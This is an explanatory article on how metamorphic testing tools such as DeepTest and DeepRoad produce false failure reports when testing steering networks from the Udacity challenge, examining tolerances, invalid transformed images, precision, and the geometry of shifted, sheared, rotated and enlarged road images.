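# False failure reports from invalid inputs in tests of deep neural networks

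## Testing a steering network without knowing the right answer

A deep neural network is a program trained on examples. Engineers give it many inputs with the answers they want, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs come close to those answers. Testing the network on new inputs requires more examples with known answers, and collecting them takes time and money. Several research groups have therefore built tools that make new test inputs by altering old ones. Such a tool darkens a photograph or draws rain over it, runs the network on the result, and reports a failure if the output changes too much. Some of these reports reflect real faults in the network. Others are false failures, caused by the altered image, the expected answer, or the amount of deviation allowed. A failure count includes both kinds, so anyone using it as evidence about safety needs to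 know what share of the failures are false.

Researchers have often used these tools to test networks that steer cars. A steering network takes an image from a forward-facing camera and returns one number, the angle at which to turn the wheels. It doesn't produce a map, a list of nearby cars or a traced lane line along the way. During training, the "right answer" for each image is how a human driver was steering when the image was taken.

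### The Udacity challenge

Much of this research uses data from one public contest. In 2016 Udacity, an online education company that was trying to build an open-source self-driving car, released road footage and invited teams to predict the driver's steering angle from the images. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reports 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images, which a dashboard camera recorded at 20 frames a second. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) describes five training videos that total about 28 minutes and cover divided highway and two-lane road, with some very tight turns. The test video lasts less than five minutes and shows only sunny weather, so testers who want rain have to create the rainy images.

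Udacity ranked the entries by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and human steering angles. Angles ran from −1 to +1. The winning team, Komanda, scored 0.0512 and the runner-up, Rambo, 0.056, according to Oinar and Kim (2022) in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*. Du and colleagues found that predicting "straight ahead" for every test image gives 0.2076. If one unit means 25 degrees, the winner's error was about 1.3 degrees, and the error from always predicting "straight ahead" was about 5.2. But Ul Haq and colleagues took the 25-degree scale from an earlier paper on testing and could find no documentation of it anywhere else, so tolerances in degrees for these models depend on one group's interpretation of the data.

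The entries differ in their inputs. Rambo merges three networks and works on the differences between consecutive frames. Chauffeur extracts features from each frame and bases its prediction on those of the last hundred. Epoch is a single network that processes one image at a time, while Autumn first computes optical flow, the pattern of apparent motion from frame to frame. The developers of a fifth model, Rwightman, never published its internals. Two testing tools from 2018 made these models well known among software engineers. Tian, Jana and colleagues built DeepTest and ran it on Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman in *DeepRoad*.

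### Relations in place of answers

A network's steering angle for a recorded frame can be compared with the human driver's, but a new image has no human angle to compare with. No one can write rules that give the correct angle for every possible picture of a road, because, as Tian and colleagues observe, that would mean recreating the logic of a human driver. Even the recorded angle is only one of several acceptable answers, since the Udacity driver's steering wavers on straight road and a car can safely tolerate small variations. Software testers call a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

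Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to test a program without knowing the correct outputs. The tester takes a test that the program has apparently passed and derives further tests from it whose outputs must have a known relation to the original output. For example, suppose a program returns 0.4695 for the sine of 28 degrees. Few people can tell by looking whether that is right, as Chen, Poon and colleagues (2021) point out in *Use of Metamorphic Relations as Knowledge Carriers to Train Deep Neural Networks*. But the sine repeats every 360 degrees, so the program must return the same value for 388 degrees. If it doesn't, the tester has found a bug without knowing the correct value of either output.

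A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation: it fixes how the output should change, or that it should stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Zhang and colleagues write it in general form as

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every input x,

where p is the program, f the change to the input and g the matching change to the output. For the 360-degree rule, f adds 360 and g does nothing. For the rule sin(−x) = −sin(x), both flip the sign. Passing proves little, because a broken program that returned zero for every angle would satisfy both rules.

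Relations also hold only under certain conditions. One example from 1998 is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Checking that a route is the shortest is hard, but the distance from A to B should equal the distance from B to A, so the tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again. In a network with one-way links, the relation no longer holds, and a tester who applied it there would report a failure in a correct program.

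For driving, the usual relation is that the same road requires roughly the same steering in different weather, so adding rain to a sunny picture should hardly change the angle. Unlike the sine rule, which is a theorem and holds exactly, this rule is a judgement about driving. Before a computer can apply it, "roughly" has to be replaced by a number called the tolerance, which is the deviation a tool allows before it counts a failure.

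### One test from start to finish

The seed image might be a frame from the Udacity test video that shows a dry road bending gently left, where the driver held the wheel 3 degrees to the left. A testing tool adds rain to this frame to produce the transformed image. DeepTest does this with Photoshop-style filters, and DeepRoad uses a generative network trained on YouTube footage of hard rain. The steering network then runs on both images and might predict 4 degrees left for the dry road and 5 degrees right for the wet one.

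DeepTest compares the network's prediction for the transformed image with the human driver's angle, while DeepRoad compares it with the network's prediction for the seed image. The gaps here are 8 and 9 degrees, respectively, so with a tolerance of 5 degrees, both tools count a failure and move on to the next frame. DeepTest reported 6,339 failures this way, and DeepRoad also reported thousands.

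The choice of comparison matters when the network is already wrong on the dry road. If its steering angle is 6 degrees off there and stays the same in the rain, comparing it with the driver's angle produces a failure that the rain didn't cause. Comparing the network's two predictions with each other misses the error because they agree, so a network that always steered straight ahead would pass every test of this kind.

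The procedure has stayed in use longer than the tools. *PSALM* (2025) describes metamorphic testing using "source" and "follow-up" test cases, which for images are the seed and the transformed image. *AutoMT* (2025), a system that uses language models to derive relations for driving from traffic rules, still builds follow-up cases from source cases. It also measures the share of follow-up cases that are valid, which the basic procedure does not. A case counts as valid only if the answer to each of three yes-or-no checks is "yes".

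### How a reported failure can be false

The simplest way for a failure report to be false is for the test image to be one that could not occur in real driving. When a tool shifts a picture 50 pixels to the right, it has nothing to fill the strip that opens on the left, so the result has a black band along that edge. Zhang and colleagues criticize such bands in DeepTest's published images, along with fog that ignores distance, whereas the density of real fog varies with depth. They argue, I think rightly, that nobody can then tell whether the flaw is in the network or in the test. A failure on such a picture may still hint at a weakness worth investigating, but it isn't an instance of bad driving, because no working camera would produce the picture.

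A transformed image can also be plausible but have a different correct answer from the seed image. Du and colleagues also shifted images sideways, but to enlarge a training set. The shifts imitated a car at a different position on the road, so they corrected the steering angle to match each one. A tester who makes the same shift but keeps the old angle will wrongly report a failure when the network steers back towards the middle of its lane. This test lacks label preservation, which requires the correct answer for the seed image to remain correct for the transformed image. As in the one-way street example, the tester has applied a relation outside the conditions under which it holds.

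Lastly, a deviation may be harmless even when the image and the expected angle are both sound. Ul Haq and colleagues calculate that at 30 kilometres an hour, an error of about 2.5 degrees takes a car one metre from the centre of its lane in 2.7 seconds, and they regard a smaller departure as safe. (Their figures fit a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course; front wheels held at that angle would bend its path and carry it further out.) It is hard to call a 2-degree deviation in one frame a fault when the next frame comes a twentieth of a second later. *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks* (2018) counted a failure only when ten predictions in a row, one second's worth, were each more than 5 degrees from the human driver's steering angle.

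Even small steering errors can matter. DeepTest and DeepRoad test offline, checking predictions on stored images. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested online, letting three of the Udacity networks drive in a simulator, where each steering command affects what the camera shows next. In one run every error stayed below 1 degree, yet the errors accumulated and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Large errors that persisted were nearly always dangerous. The average error reached 2.5 degrees in 76 of 270 cases, and in all but two of those the car strayed about a metre or more. The two exceptions happened on roads too short for the car to drift any further. No fixed number of degrees therefore separates harmless errors from dangerous ones, but a tool that judges frames one at a time still has to set a threshold. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a tight tolerance produces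 false failures and a loose one hides real ones.

### Two meanings of "invalid"

Researchers define invalid test inputs in different ways. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a human who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for a network that classifies animals, though the network will still label it as an animal because it accepts any image of the right dimensions. The paper distinguishes validity from realism, since a heavily edited picture of a dog can look absurd and still be recognisable as an animal. This distinction is awkward for steering, because a road scene with a black band down one side is easy enough to steer by and so might pass as recognisable, although no working camera would produce it.

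Other work uses "invalid" for inputs unlike the training data. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) reports that recent studies use this definition and look for inputs that are under-represented in the training set. DeepRoad's validator, a program that decides automatically whether an input is valid, applies the same principle by measuring how far an image lies from a sample of training images. When Zhang and colleagues gave it real footage of hard rain and heavy snow, filmed through a windscreen, it could reject all of the rain and most of the snow as invalid, even though nothing was wrong with the images.

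Rejecting inputs unlike the training data makes sense as a safeguard in a moving car, since a network trained only in sunshine should perhaps return control to the driver in a snowstorm. But it is the wrong standard for judging test results. Testers most want to examine rare and unfamiliar conditions, and a failure in real snow is genuine however little snow the training set contained. For a failure count, an input is invalid if it could not occur in the system's domain or if its expected answer no longer holds.

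### Precision, and one fault reported many times

The share of reported failures that are genuine is the precision of a tool:

precision = genuine reported failures / all reported failures.

If a tool reports 200 failures and 150 are genuine, its precision is 75 percent. Precision doesn't measure how many failures the tool missed. It is also hard to determine, because someone has to decide which reports are genuine, and the tool exists because nobody could supply right answers in bulk. People can judge a few hundred images by eye, but tens of thousands would be difficult.

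High precision doesn't measure how many faults the network has. If the network misreads one particular bend in the rain, five seconds of that bend at 20 frames a second supply 100 seed images, and the tool may report 100 failures. All of them are genuine, so precision is perfect, but there is only one fault. For this reason, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call it highly misleading to compare testing methods by failure rates. They instead estimate the number of faults by clustering. An image-recognition network turns each failing input into a list of features, an algorithm groups inputs with similar features, and each group counts as one fault. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) uses the same approach and calls the result an approximation, because the method assumes that different clusters have different causes.

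Clustering corrects for repeated failure reports but does not remove false ones. A hundred pictures with the same black band could form a tight cluster, and the tester would then record a fault that the network does not have.

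## How DeepTest counted 6,339 failures

Tian and colleagues used DeepTest to count 6,339 failures in Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Before counting, they chose which alterations to make, how strong to make each one, how large a steering error to allow and which alterations to leave out. They published most of these choices, along with counts for dozens of other settings, so readers can retrace the total and see how much it depends on the settings.

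### The nine transformations

DeepTest alters seed images in nine ways. Seven of them are simple image-processing operations, each with ten settings.

| Transformation | Effect on the image | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | adds a constant to every pixel value | 10 to 100, in steps of 10 |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value by a constant | 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Translation | shifts the picture by the same distance sideways and vertically | 10 to 100 pixels, in steps of 10 |
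| Scaling | enlarges the picture | 1.5 to 6 times, in steps of 0.5 |
| Shear | slants the picture sideways | factors of −0.1 to −1.0, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | turns the picture | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 |
| Blurring | recalculates each pixel from its neighbours | ten settings across four kinds of filter |

The other two are rain and fog, which Tian and colleagues made by layering Photoshop filters. They give no settings but cite two online tutorials, one titled "Add Dramatic Rain to a Photo in Photoshop". According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), DeepRoad's developers objected that adding lines to a dry scene doesn't reproduce rain. Tian and colleagues concede that real conditions may not exactly reproduce their pictures, because the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops are unpredictable.

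Tian and colleagues extend the weather relation to lighting, blurring, and small shifts, enlargements, slants and rotations. But many settings in the table are large. At the Udacity frames' resolution of 640 by 480 pixels, a 100-pixel shift moves the picture by about a sixth of its width and a fifth of its height. Enlarging a picture to six times its width and height within the same frame leaves one thirty-sixth of the scene in view. A shear factor of −1.0 slants upright poles by 45 degrees. Changes this large can alter the correct steering angle, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge for a 30-degree rotation.

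### The coverage-guided search

DeepTest also combines transformations. There are too many combinations to try them all, so a search program uses neuron coverage to choose which ones to keep. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that a set of inputs activates. A neuron counts as active when its output, scaled relative to the rest of its layer, exceeds 0.2.

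DeepTest assumes that a network behaves similarly on inputs that activate similar neurons, so activating new neurons should bring out new behaviour. Tian and colleagues checked whether neuron coverage varied with the steering angle. The correlation was strong for Epoch, at 0.78. For Chauffeur and Rambo it was about −0.1, which is very weak, though statistically significant in such a large sample.

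DeepTest starts from a seed image and applies two transformations with random settings. If the result activates neurons that no earlier image had activated, the program saves it as a test, queues the two transformations for reuse and adds the new image to those waiting to be altered. Otherwise it tries another pair, and after a fixed number of unsuccessful attempts it moves on to the next image. Because saved images can be altered again, a single test can end up with four, six or more transformations.

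From 100 seed images, the search produced 254 tests for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. The 254 tests activated 88 percent of the neurons in the part of Chauffeur that processes images, compared with 46 percent for the 100 seeds and 75 percent for 7,000 copies with one transformation each. But no step in the search checks whether the picture still looks like a road or whether the human driver's steering angle still applies to it.

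### The tolerance in degrees

Requiring a network to match the human driver's angle exactly would be too strict, because the networks miss it slightly even on unaltered images. Tian and colleagues therefore tied the tolerance to the size of those ordinary errors. A prediction passes if

(human angle − predicted angle)² ≤ λ × MSE,

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images and λ (lambda) is a multiplier that the tester chooses. They used λ = 5 for the total of 6,339. With their scale of 25 degrees per unit, the rule becomes

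tolerance in degrees = 25 × √(λ × MSE).

DeepTest's table of models gives Chauffeur an MSE of 0.06, which would make its tolerance 25 × √0.3, or 13.7 degrees. But the 0.06 is almost certainly not a mean squared error. The same table lists a previously reported "MSE" of 0.06 for both Rambo and Chauffeur, which matches their rounded contest scores. Those scores were root mean square errors of 0.056 for Rambo and, according to Ul Haq and colleagues, 0.058 for Chauffeur.

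Comparison with a model that always predicts "straight ahead" also suggests that 0.06 is not a true mean squared error. Du and colleagues found that such a model has a root mean squared error of 0.2076, which is equivalent to a mean squared error of 0.043. If 0.06 were a mean squared error, the networks that came second and third in the contest would have steered less accurately than that model.

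Tian and colleagues themselves measured errors of the same size, 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, so these are very probably square roots of the MSE as well. Squaring Chauffeur's 0.06 gives a true MSE of 0.0036 and a tolerance of 25 × √0.018, or 3.4 degrees. The same calculation gives 2.8 degrees for Rambo and 5.6 for Epoch.

Because the column is mislabelled, Chauffeur's tolerance could have been either 3.4 degrees, which the formula gives as written, or 13.7 degrees, if the software multiplied λ by the unsquared 0.06. The lower tolerance would make DeepTest report many deviations that do no harm in a single frame, while the higher one would let through a 10-degree error, four times the average error that Ul Haq and colleagues treat as the limit of safe steering.

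Sources differ on what the steering labels measure. Tian and colleagues and Ul Haq and colleagues both take a label of 1 to mean 25 degrees, while Du and colleagues describe the labels as one divided by the turning radius in metres. The second description is very unlikely to be right for these data, because a typical label of 0.2 would then mean a radius of about five metres, which is roughly the tightest circle a car can drive and too tight for a highway.

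On either reading, a less accurate network is allowed larger errors. If the tolerance is 2.8 degrees for Rambo and 5.6 degrees for Epoch, a prediction 4 degrees from the human driver's counts as a failure for Rambo but not for Epoch. The failure counts for different networks are therefore based on different standards.

Some unaltered images would also break the rule, because DeepTest compares predictions with the human angle. At λ = 5, up to a fifth of them could mathematically do so, but Tian and colleagues don't report how many did. They report a mean squared error of 0.41 for the transformed images that broke the rule, against 0.035 for the corresponding seed images, and take this as a sign of faulty behaviour. But DeepTest had selected those transformed images for their large errors, so their average error was bound to be large.

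### A filter that can discard real failures

A large rotation changes the correct steering angle by an amount that nobody can determine without knowing what is in the picture. To keep such cases out of the count, Tian and colleagues added a second threshold, ε (epsilon). For each transformation at each setting, they compared the network's mean squared error on the transformed images with its error on the originals. They counted failures only where

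|MSE on transformed images − MSE on originals| ≤ ε,

and for the published total they set ε to 0.03.

DeepTest relies on the idea that a transformation that doesn't change the correct answers should also leave the average error about the same. But the average error can rise either because the transformation changed the correct answers or because the network handles the altered images badly. A tester wants to remove the first kind of case and keep the second, and the average error can't separate them. The reasoning is circular because the network's performance determines which tests of that performance count.

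A made-up example shows the effect. It takes the formulas as written and assumes that Chauffeur's true mean squared error (MSE) is 0.0036. Suppose Chauffeur receives 1,000 brightened images, steers 10 degrees wrong on 100 of them and makes its usual errors on the rest. Its MSE rises to about 0.019. The increase is less than 0.03, so DeepTest reports about 100 failures. If Chauffeur instead steers 10 degrees wrong on 250 of the images, its MSE rises to about 0.043. The increase now exceeds 0.03, so DeepTest excludes the whole setting from its count and reports no failures, even though the network performs much worse.

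The filter can also accept image changes that alter the correct steering angle. If a sideways shift calls for a steering correction but the network's angles stay close to the old ones, its average error barely changes, and the filter treats the shift as harmless.

For the same reason, the gaps in the published results are hard to interpret. For shear, the breakdown lists 23 failures for Rambo and dashes for Chauffeur and Epoch. Tian and colleagues take the dashes to mean that these two networks had no such failures. But the dashes could also mean that both networks did so badly on sheared images that the filter removed every setting.

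Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to rain or fog, because they expected neither would change the correct steering angle. They also exempted guided search, because its images combine several transformations, so there is no single one to remove. Rain, fog and guided search account for 6,009 of the 6,339 failures, or 95 percent. The exemption for guided search is hard to defend, because its images can contain the same large rotations that made the filter necessary, along with other changes.

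Fog might not have passed the filter in any case. In a separate experiment, Epoch's error was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 on foggy ones. If these are mean squared errors, as labelled, the increase of 0.08 is larger than any ε that Tian and colleagues tried. If they are root mean squared errors, the mean squared error increases by only 0.022, and fog passes at ε = 0.03.

### How the count changes with the settings

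Tian and colleagues published counts for every whole value of λ from 1 to 10, and for simple transformations they also varied ε from 0.01 to 0.05. The table below gives five of the ten rows, with ε at 0.03 for the simple transformations. Both tolerance columns are for Chauffeur. The first uses 0.06 squared, as the formula is written, and the second uses 0.06 unsquared.

| λ | Tolerance, 0.06 squared | Tolerance, 0.06 unsquared | Simple transformations | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
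|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5° | 6.1° | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2.6° | 10.6° | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 3.4° | 13.7° | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 7 | 4.0° | 16.2° | 89 | 3,732 | 287 | 721 |
| 10 | 4.7° | 19.4° | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

Between the first row and the last, the count for simple transformations falls from 23,391 to 3, with the same networks and images. The total for all four groups falls from 39,690 to 3,464. Changing ε has a smaller but still considerable effect. At λ = 5, simple transformations yield 95 failures with ε at 0.01 and 641 with ε at 0.05. Tian and colleagues don't explain why they chose λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, but they deserve credit for printing the whole grid, which lets readers see how sensitive the total is to these choices.

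The choice of λ affects which weakness looks most serious as well as how many failures DeepTest counts. Simple transformations make up 59 percent of failures at λ = 1 and almost none at λ = 10, where fog alone accounts for 81 percent.

These counts also offer some evidence about which tolerance the software used. Under the formula as written, the tolerance at λ = 1 equals the network's root mean square error, and at λ = 10 it is about three times that. If steering errors followed a bell curve, roughly one in 200 of the 23,391 failures at λ = 1 would remain at λ = 10, which is more than 100. DeepTest reported only 3. Real steering errors probably include more large ones than a bell curve would. When Ul Haq and colleagues reran Chauffeur, its root mean square error was 1.7 times its mean absolute error, compared with 1.25 times for a bell curve.

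The choice of ε also suggests that the software used the unsquared figures. An allowance of 0.03 is half of 0.06 but more than eight times 0.0036, which would be a strange way to require that two errors be close. Neither argument is conclusive, but both suggest that Chauffeur's tolerance was nearer 14 degrees than 3. If so, harmless small deviations would explain few of the 6,339 failures, and the main doubts would concern the images and the expected answers.

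In the DeepTest paper's text, the totals are 4,448 failures for rain and 741 for fog, but both tables that report these totals have 741 for rain and 4,448 for fog. The text also has 821 failures for guided search, where the tables have 820. The breakdown by network adds up to the tables' figures, so the errors are in the text.

The other error is in the grid, which lists 4,884 failures for simple transformations at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05. That count is too high, because every failure at λ = 4 is also a failure at λ = 3, where the tolerance is tighter, and the grid lists only 3,376 failures at λ = 3 for the same ε. The next cell, for fog, also contains 4,884, so someone probably copied that number by mistake. The correct count must be between 1,064, the count at ε = 0.04, and 3,376.

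### Most of the failures come from Rambo in fog

The table below breaks down the published total. The last column gives the number of reports that Tian and colleagues judged false when they checked them by eye.

| Source of failures | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple transformations | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 (8.2%) |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 (5.6%) |
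| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 (3.1%) |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 (0.8%) |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 | 130 (2.1%) |

Rambo failed 4,112 times in fog, which is 65 percent of the 6,339 failures. Its tight tolerance can't explain much of that number, because Chauffeur's tolerance was only slightly looser and Chauffeur failed 201 times in fog.

Rambo's reliance on differences between consecutive frames may partly explain its many failures in fog. If Tian and colleagues laid the same fog over every frame, subtracting one frame from the next would remove the fog pattern but leave the differences fainter than usual. Identical rain streaks would mostly cancel out, which would fit with Rambo failing only 27 times in rain. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't describe how the fog varied from frame to frame. Real fog and rain change as a car drives through them, so if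 the guess is right, most of DeepTest's failures came from a sequence of images that no camera would record.

The 4,112 reports may also all come from a single fault. At 20 frames a second, 4,112 frames are less than three and a half minutes of driving. Tian and colleagues call the failures in this breakdown "unique", but they evidently did not group similar failures together, because the totals match those in the grid exactly.

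Epoch was the least accurate of the three networks but had the fewest failures, 393. One likely reason is its looser tolerance. Another is that its developers, according to Oinar and Kim, trained it on images with small rotations and random changes in brightness. Tian and colleagues retrained Epoch following the developers' instructions, and in their tests it had 32 brightness failures, compared with 97 for Chauffeur. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

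### The missing denominator

Tian and colleagues don't state how many images they tested to find the 6,339 failures, so the paper gives no failure rate. One of their coverage experiments used 1,000 seed images and 70,000 transformed copies, and another used 100 seeds and 7,000 copies, but they don't say whether they used the same images to count failures.

The grid does set upper limits on the failure rates. Changing λ while ε stays fixed doesn't change which tests are counted. Simple transformations produced 23,391 failures at λ = 1, so there were at least that many tests, and the 330 failures at λ = 5 are at most 1.4 percent of them. The same reasoning gives a maximum of 12 percent for rain, 49 percent for fog and 71 percent for guided search, though the true rates could be far lower.

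If the guided-search failures came from the 1,339 images that the coverage experiment generated, Rambo failed on 77 percent of its images, Chauffeur on 35 percent and Epoch on 29 percent. If Tian and colleagues added fog once to each of the 5,614 frames of the Udacity test video, Rambo failed on 73 percent of the foggy frames, Chauffeur on 3.6 percent and Epoch on 2.4 percent. The fog assumption is less certain, because elsewhere in the paper they added fog to a recording labelled HMB_3 and don't give its length.

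A developer would learn much more from these rates than from the total. A network that fails on three quarters of foggy frames has a general problem with foggy images, while one that fails on 2 or 3 percent has trouble with particular scenes.

### The authors' own check

Tian and colleagues checked the reported failures by eye and judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false positives, which puts DeepTest's precision at about 98 percent. They call the check subjective and approximate, and say that all the authors reviewed the images and agreed on which reports were false. The paper mentions no outside reviewers.

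The overall false share of 2 percent depends heavily on Rambo in fog, where DeepTest counted only 28 of 4,112 reports as false. Without that group the share rises to 4.6 percent, and it is much higher in some of the smaller groups. In rain, 11 of Rambo's 27 failures were false, and 14 of Epoch's 129 failures on simple transformations were too. DeepTest found no false reports among Epoch's 264 failures in rain, fog and guided search. Because the share varies so much between groups, the 2 percent can't be applied to another network or another mix of transformations.

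It also does not apply to other tolerances, because the check covered only λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. At λ = 1, DeepTest reported more than six times as many failures. A tighter tolerance counts smaller deviations as failures, and these are more likely to be harmless.

They also defined false reports narrowly, counting a report as false only if the network's output was in fact safe. For example, DeepTest reported a failure on an image shifted by 50 pixels in each direction, but Epoch's steering was acceptable. This definition catches cases where the tolerance was too tight and some where the expected angle was wrong, but it doesn't catch images that could never occur. If a network steers off the road in a picture with a black band down one side or with fog that doesn't vary with distance, the output is unsafe and the report counts as genuine.

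This may be why fog has the lowest false share of the four groups, even though DeepRoad's developers singled out DeepTest's fog as unrealistic. An unrealistic image can cause a large error in a network's output, and the larger the error, the less likely a reviewer is to call the output safe. The simple transformations have the highest false share, and their failures were also the closest to the tolerance, since nearly all disappear by λ = 10. A reviewer who asked instead whether each picture could have come from a working camera might well rank the groups differently.

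A blog summary of the paper, also titled *DeepTest* (2018), incorrectly reports that manual checking found two false positives. The paper counts 130 and prints two of them as examples.

No one appears to have published an independent check of the 6,339 images, although Tian and colleagues put failing examples on a public website. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) studied how realistic transformations affect a driving network's coverage and output, but they created new images. The 2 percent figure therefore still depends on the judgement of the people who built the tool.

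## When transforming an image changes the correct steering angle

DeepTest shifts, rotates, slants and enlarges photographs of roads, then checks whether the network gives each altered copy the steering angle the driver used in the original. Geometry can show when the alteration has changed the correct angle. A camera maps directions in the world to positions in the picture by a fixed rule, so a tester can work out what car and camera would have produced the altered picture, and then how a good driver would steer that car.

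### A shifted picture looks like a turned car

Suppose an ideal camera points straight ahead. An object at an angle θ to one side appears at a distance

x = f × tan θ

from the middle of the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the picture is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees from edge to edge, an object 30 degrees to the side lands on the edge, 320 pixels from the middle. That makes f = 320 / tan 30°, or about 554 pixels.

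When a car points along a straight road, the lane lines meet at the horizon in the middle of the picture. Shift the picture 50 pixels to the right and they meet 50 pixels right of the middle. The road now seems to run off to the right of the car's nose at an angle of

arctan(50 / 554) ≈ 5.2 degrees.

The car seems to have turned 5.2 degrees to the left. With a shift of 100 pixels, it seems to have turned 10.2 degrees. A good driver who saw either view would steer right.

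The 5.2-degree figure assumes a 60-degree field of view. With a 90-degree lens, the same 50-pixel shift would look like a turn of 8.9 degrees. Shifting the picture also only approximates a turn. If a real camera turned by 5.2 degrees, objects 25 degrees to the side would move by about 60 pixels instead of 50, and new scenery would appear where the shifted picture has a black band. The two pictures agree closely near the middle, where most of the distant road is.

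The steering angle needed to correct a car that has turned 5 degrees off course depends on the car's speed and on how soon the driver wants to be straight again, so it isn't simply 5 degrees. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues allowed two seconds in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), an early NVIDIA paper on steering networks, and the table below does the same. It assumes a straight road, a steady speed, tyres that don't slip and 2.8 metres between the axles. The front-wheel angle is then roughly 2.8 metres times the curvature of the car's path.

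The smaller figure in each range is for a driver who only realigns the car with the road, following one gentle arc. The arc's curvature is ψ/D, where ψ is the apparent turn in radians and D is the distance the car covers in two seconds. The larger figure is for a driver who also returns to the original line and so must steer harder at first. On a simple cubic curve that does this, the initial curvature is 4ψ/D.

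| Sideways shift | Apparent turn of the car | Correction at 30 km/h | Correction at 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 1.0° | 0.2° to 0.7° | 0.1° to 0.2° |
| 50 pixels | 5.2° | 0.9° to 3.5° | 0.3° to 1.2° |
| 100 pixels | 10.2° | 1.7° to 6.9° | 0.6° to 2.3° |

Shifting an image produces false failures mainly when the road is slow, the shift is large and the tolerance is tight. DeepTest's tolerance for Chauffeur was either 3.4 or 13.7 degrees, depending on how its software applied the formula. On a slow road, a network that fully corrected its steering for the shift would slightly exceed a 3.4-degree tolerance after a 50-pixel shift and far exceed it after a 100-pixel shift. With a tolerance of 13.7 degrees, or at highway speed with either tolerance, the correction alone would never cause a failure.

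### Slants, rotations and enlargements

Moving a car sideways changes the view differently from turning it, because distant hills stay where they are while the nearby road slides across the picture. For a camera at height h above flat ground, a point Z metres ahead appears f × h / Z pixels below the horizon. If the car moves d metres sideways, that point moves f × d / Z pixels. Dividing one by the other gives

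movement of a row = (d / h) × its distance below the horizon,

which is a shear with a factor of d/h. With the camera 1.5 metres up, DeepTest's gentlest shear, 0.1, corresponds to a car 15 centimetres out of place. That is ordinary driving: Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, put the typical spread of human drivers around the lane centre at 20 centimetres. The strongest shear, 1.0, corresponds to 1.5 metres, enough to put part of the car in the next lane. (Du and colleagues used plain shifts to imitate a displaced car. A plain shift fits a turned car better, though the correction has the same direction either way.)

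A shear imitates sideways movement only if the horizon stays still, and the shear matrix that Tian and colleagues printed doesn't keep it still. In OpenCV, the image library they used, coordinates start at the top-left corner, so the matrix applied literally would fix the top edge and move everything below it. With the horizon halfway down the picture, a shear factor of 0.1 would add an apparent turn of 2.5 degrees, and a factor of 1.0 would add 23 degrees, on top of the correction that the sideways movement already requires.

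Rotating a picture about its middle corresponds to camera roll, like tilting one's head. If only the camera has rolled, the correct steering angle stays the same because the car's position on the road hasn't changed. For the whole car to lean 30 degrees on a level road, the wheels on one side would have to be about 80 centimetres higher than those on the other. But the printed rotation matrix rotates the picture about its top-left corner, which also shifts the middle sideways. This shift adds an apparent turn of 1.3 degrees to a 3-degree rotation and 16 degrees to a 30-degree one.

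Enlarging an image has the same effect as using a longer lens. A factor of 1.5 narrows a 60-degree view to 42 degrees, and a factor of 6 narrows it to 11. The correct steering angle is unchanged because the car hasn't moved, but a network trained with one lens can't detect the change. If the image is enlarged about its centre and the horizon passes through that point, every point on a flat road looks 1.5 times nearer while the lane keeps its width. The radius of a bend then looks 1.5², or 2.25, times smaller, so a bend with a radius of 500 metres looks like one of 222 metres. At a factor of 6, it looks like one of 14 metres. A network that steers for the tighter bend is responding sensibly to the image, but it breaks DeepTest's rule.

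If the software applied the scaling matrix literally, the result would be worse. Doubling the picture's width and height from its top-left corner leaves only the top-left quarter in the frame, and with the horizon halfway down, that quarter contains no road.

### The same alteration with a new answer

NVIDIA's engineers altered road images in much the same way, but they did it to train a network, and they changed the correct steering angles to match. Bojarski and colleagues explained in 2016 that recordings of good human driving were not enough, because good drivers seldom get into trouble. A network that learns only from them doesn't learn how to recover, and the car slowly drifts off the road. The engineers added images in which the car appeared off to one side of the lane centre or turned away from the direction of the road.

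Two extra cameras recorded real views from either side of the main camera. The engineers made the other views by warping the image from the nearest camera, as if everything below the horizon lay on flat ground and everything above it were infinitely far away. They drew the size of each change from a normal distribution with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. They gave each new image a new steering label that would return the car to the desired position and direction in two seconds.

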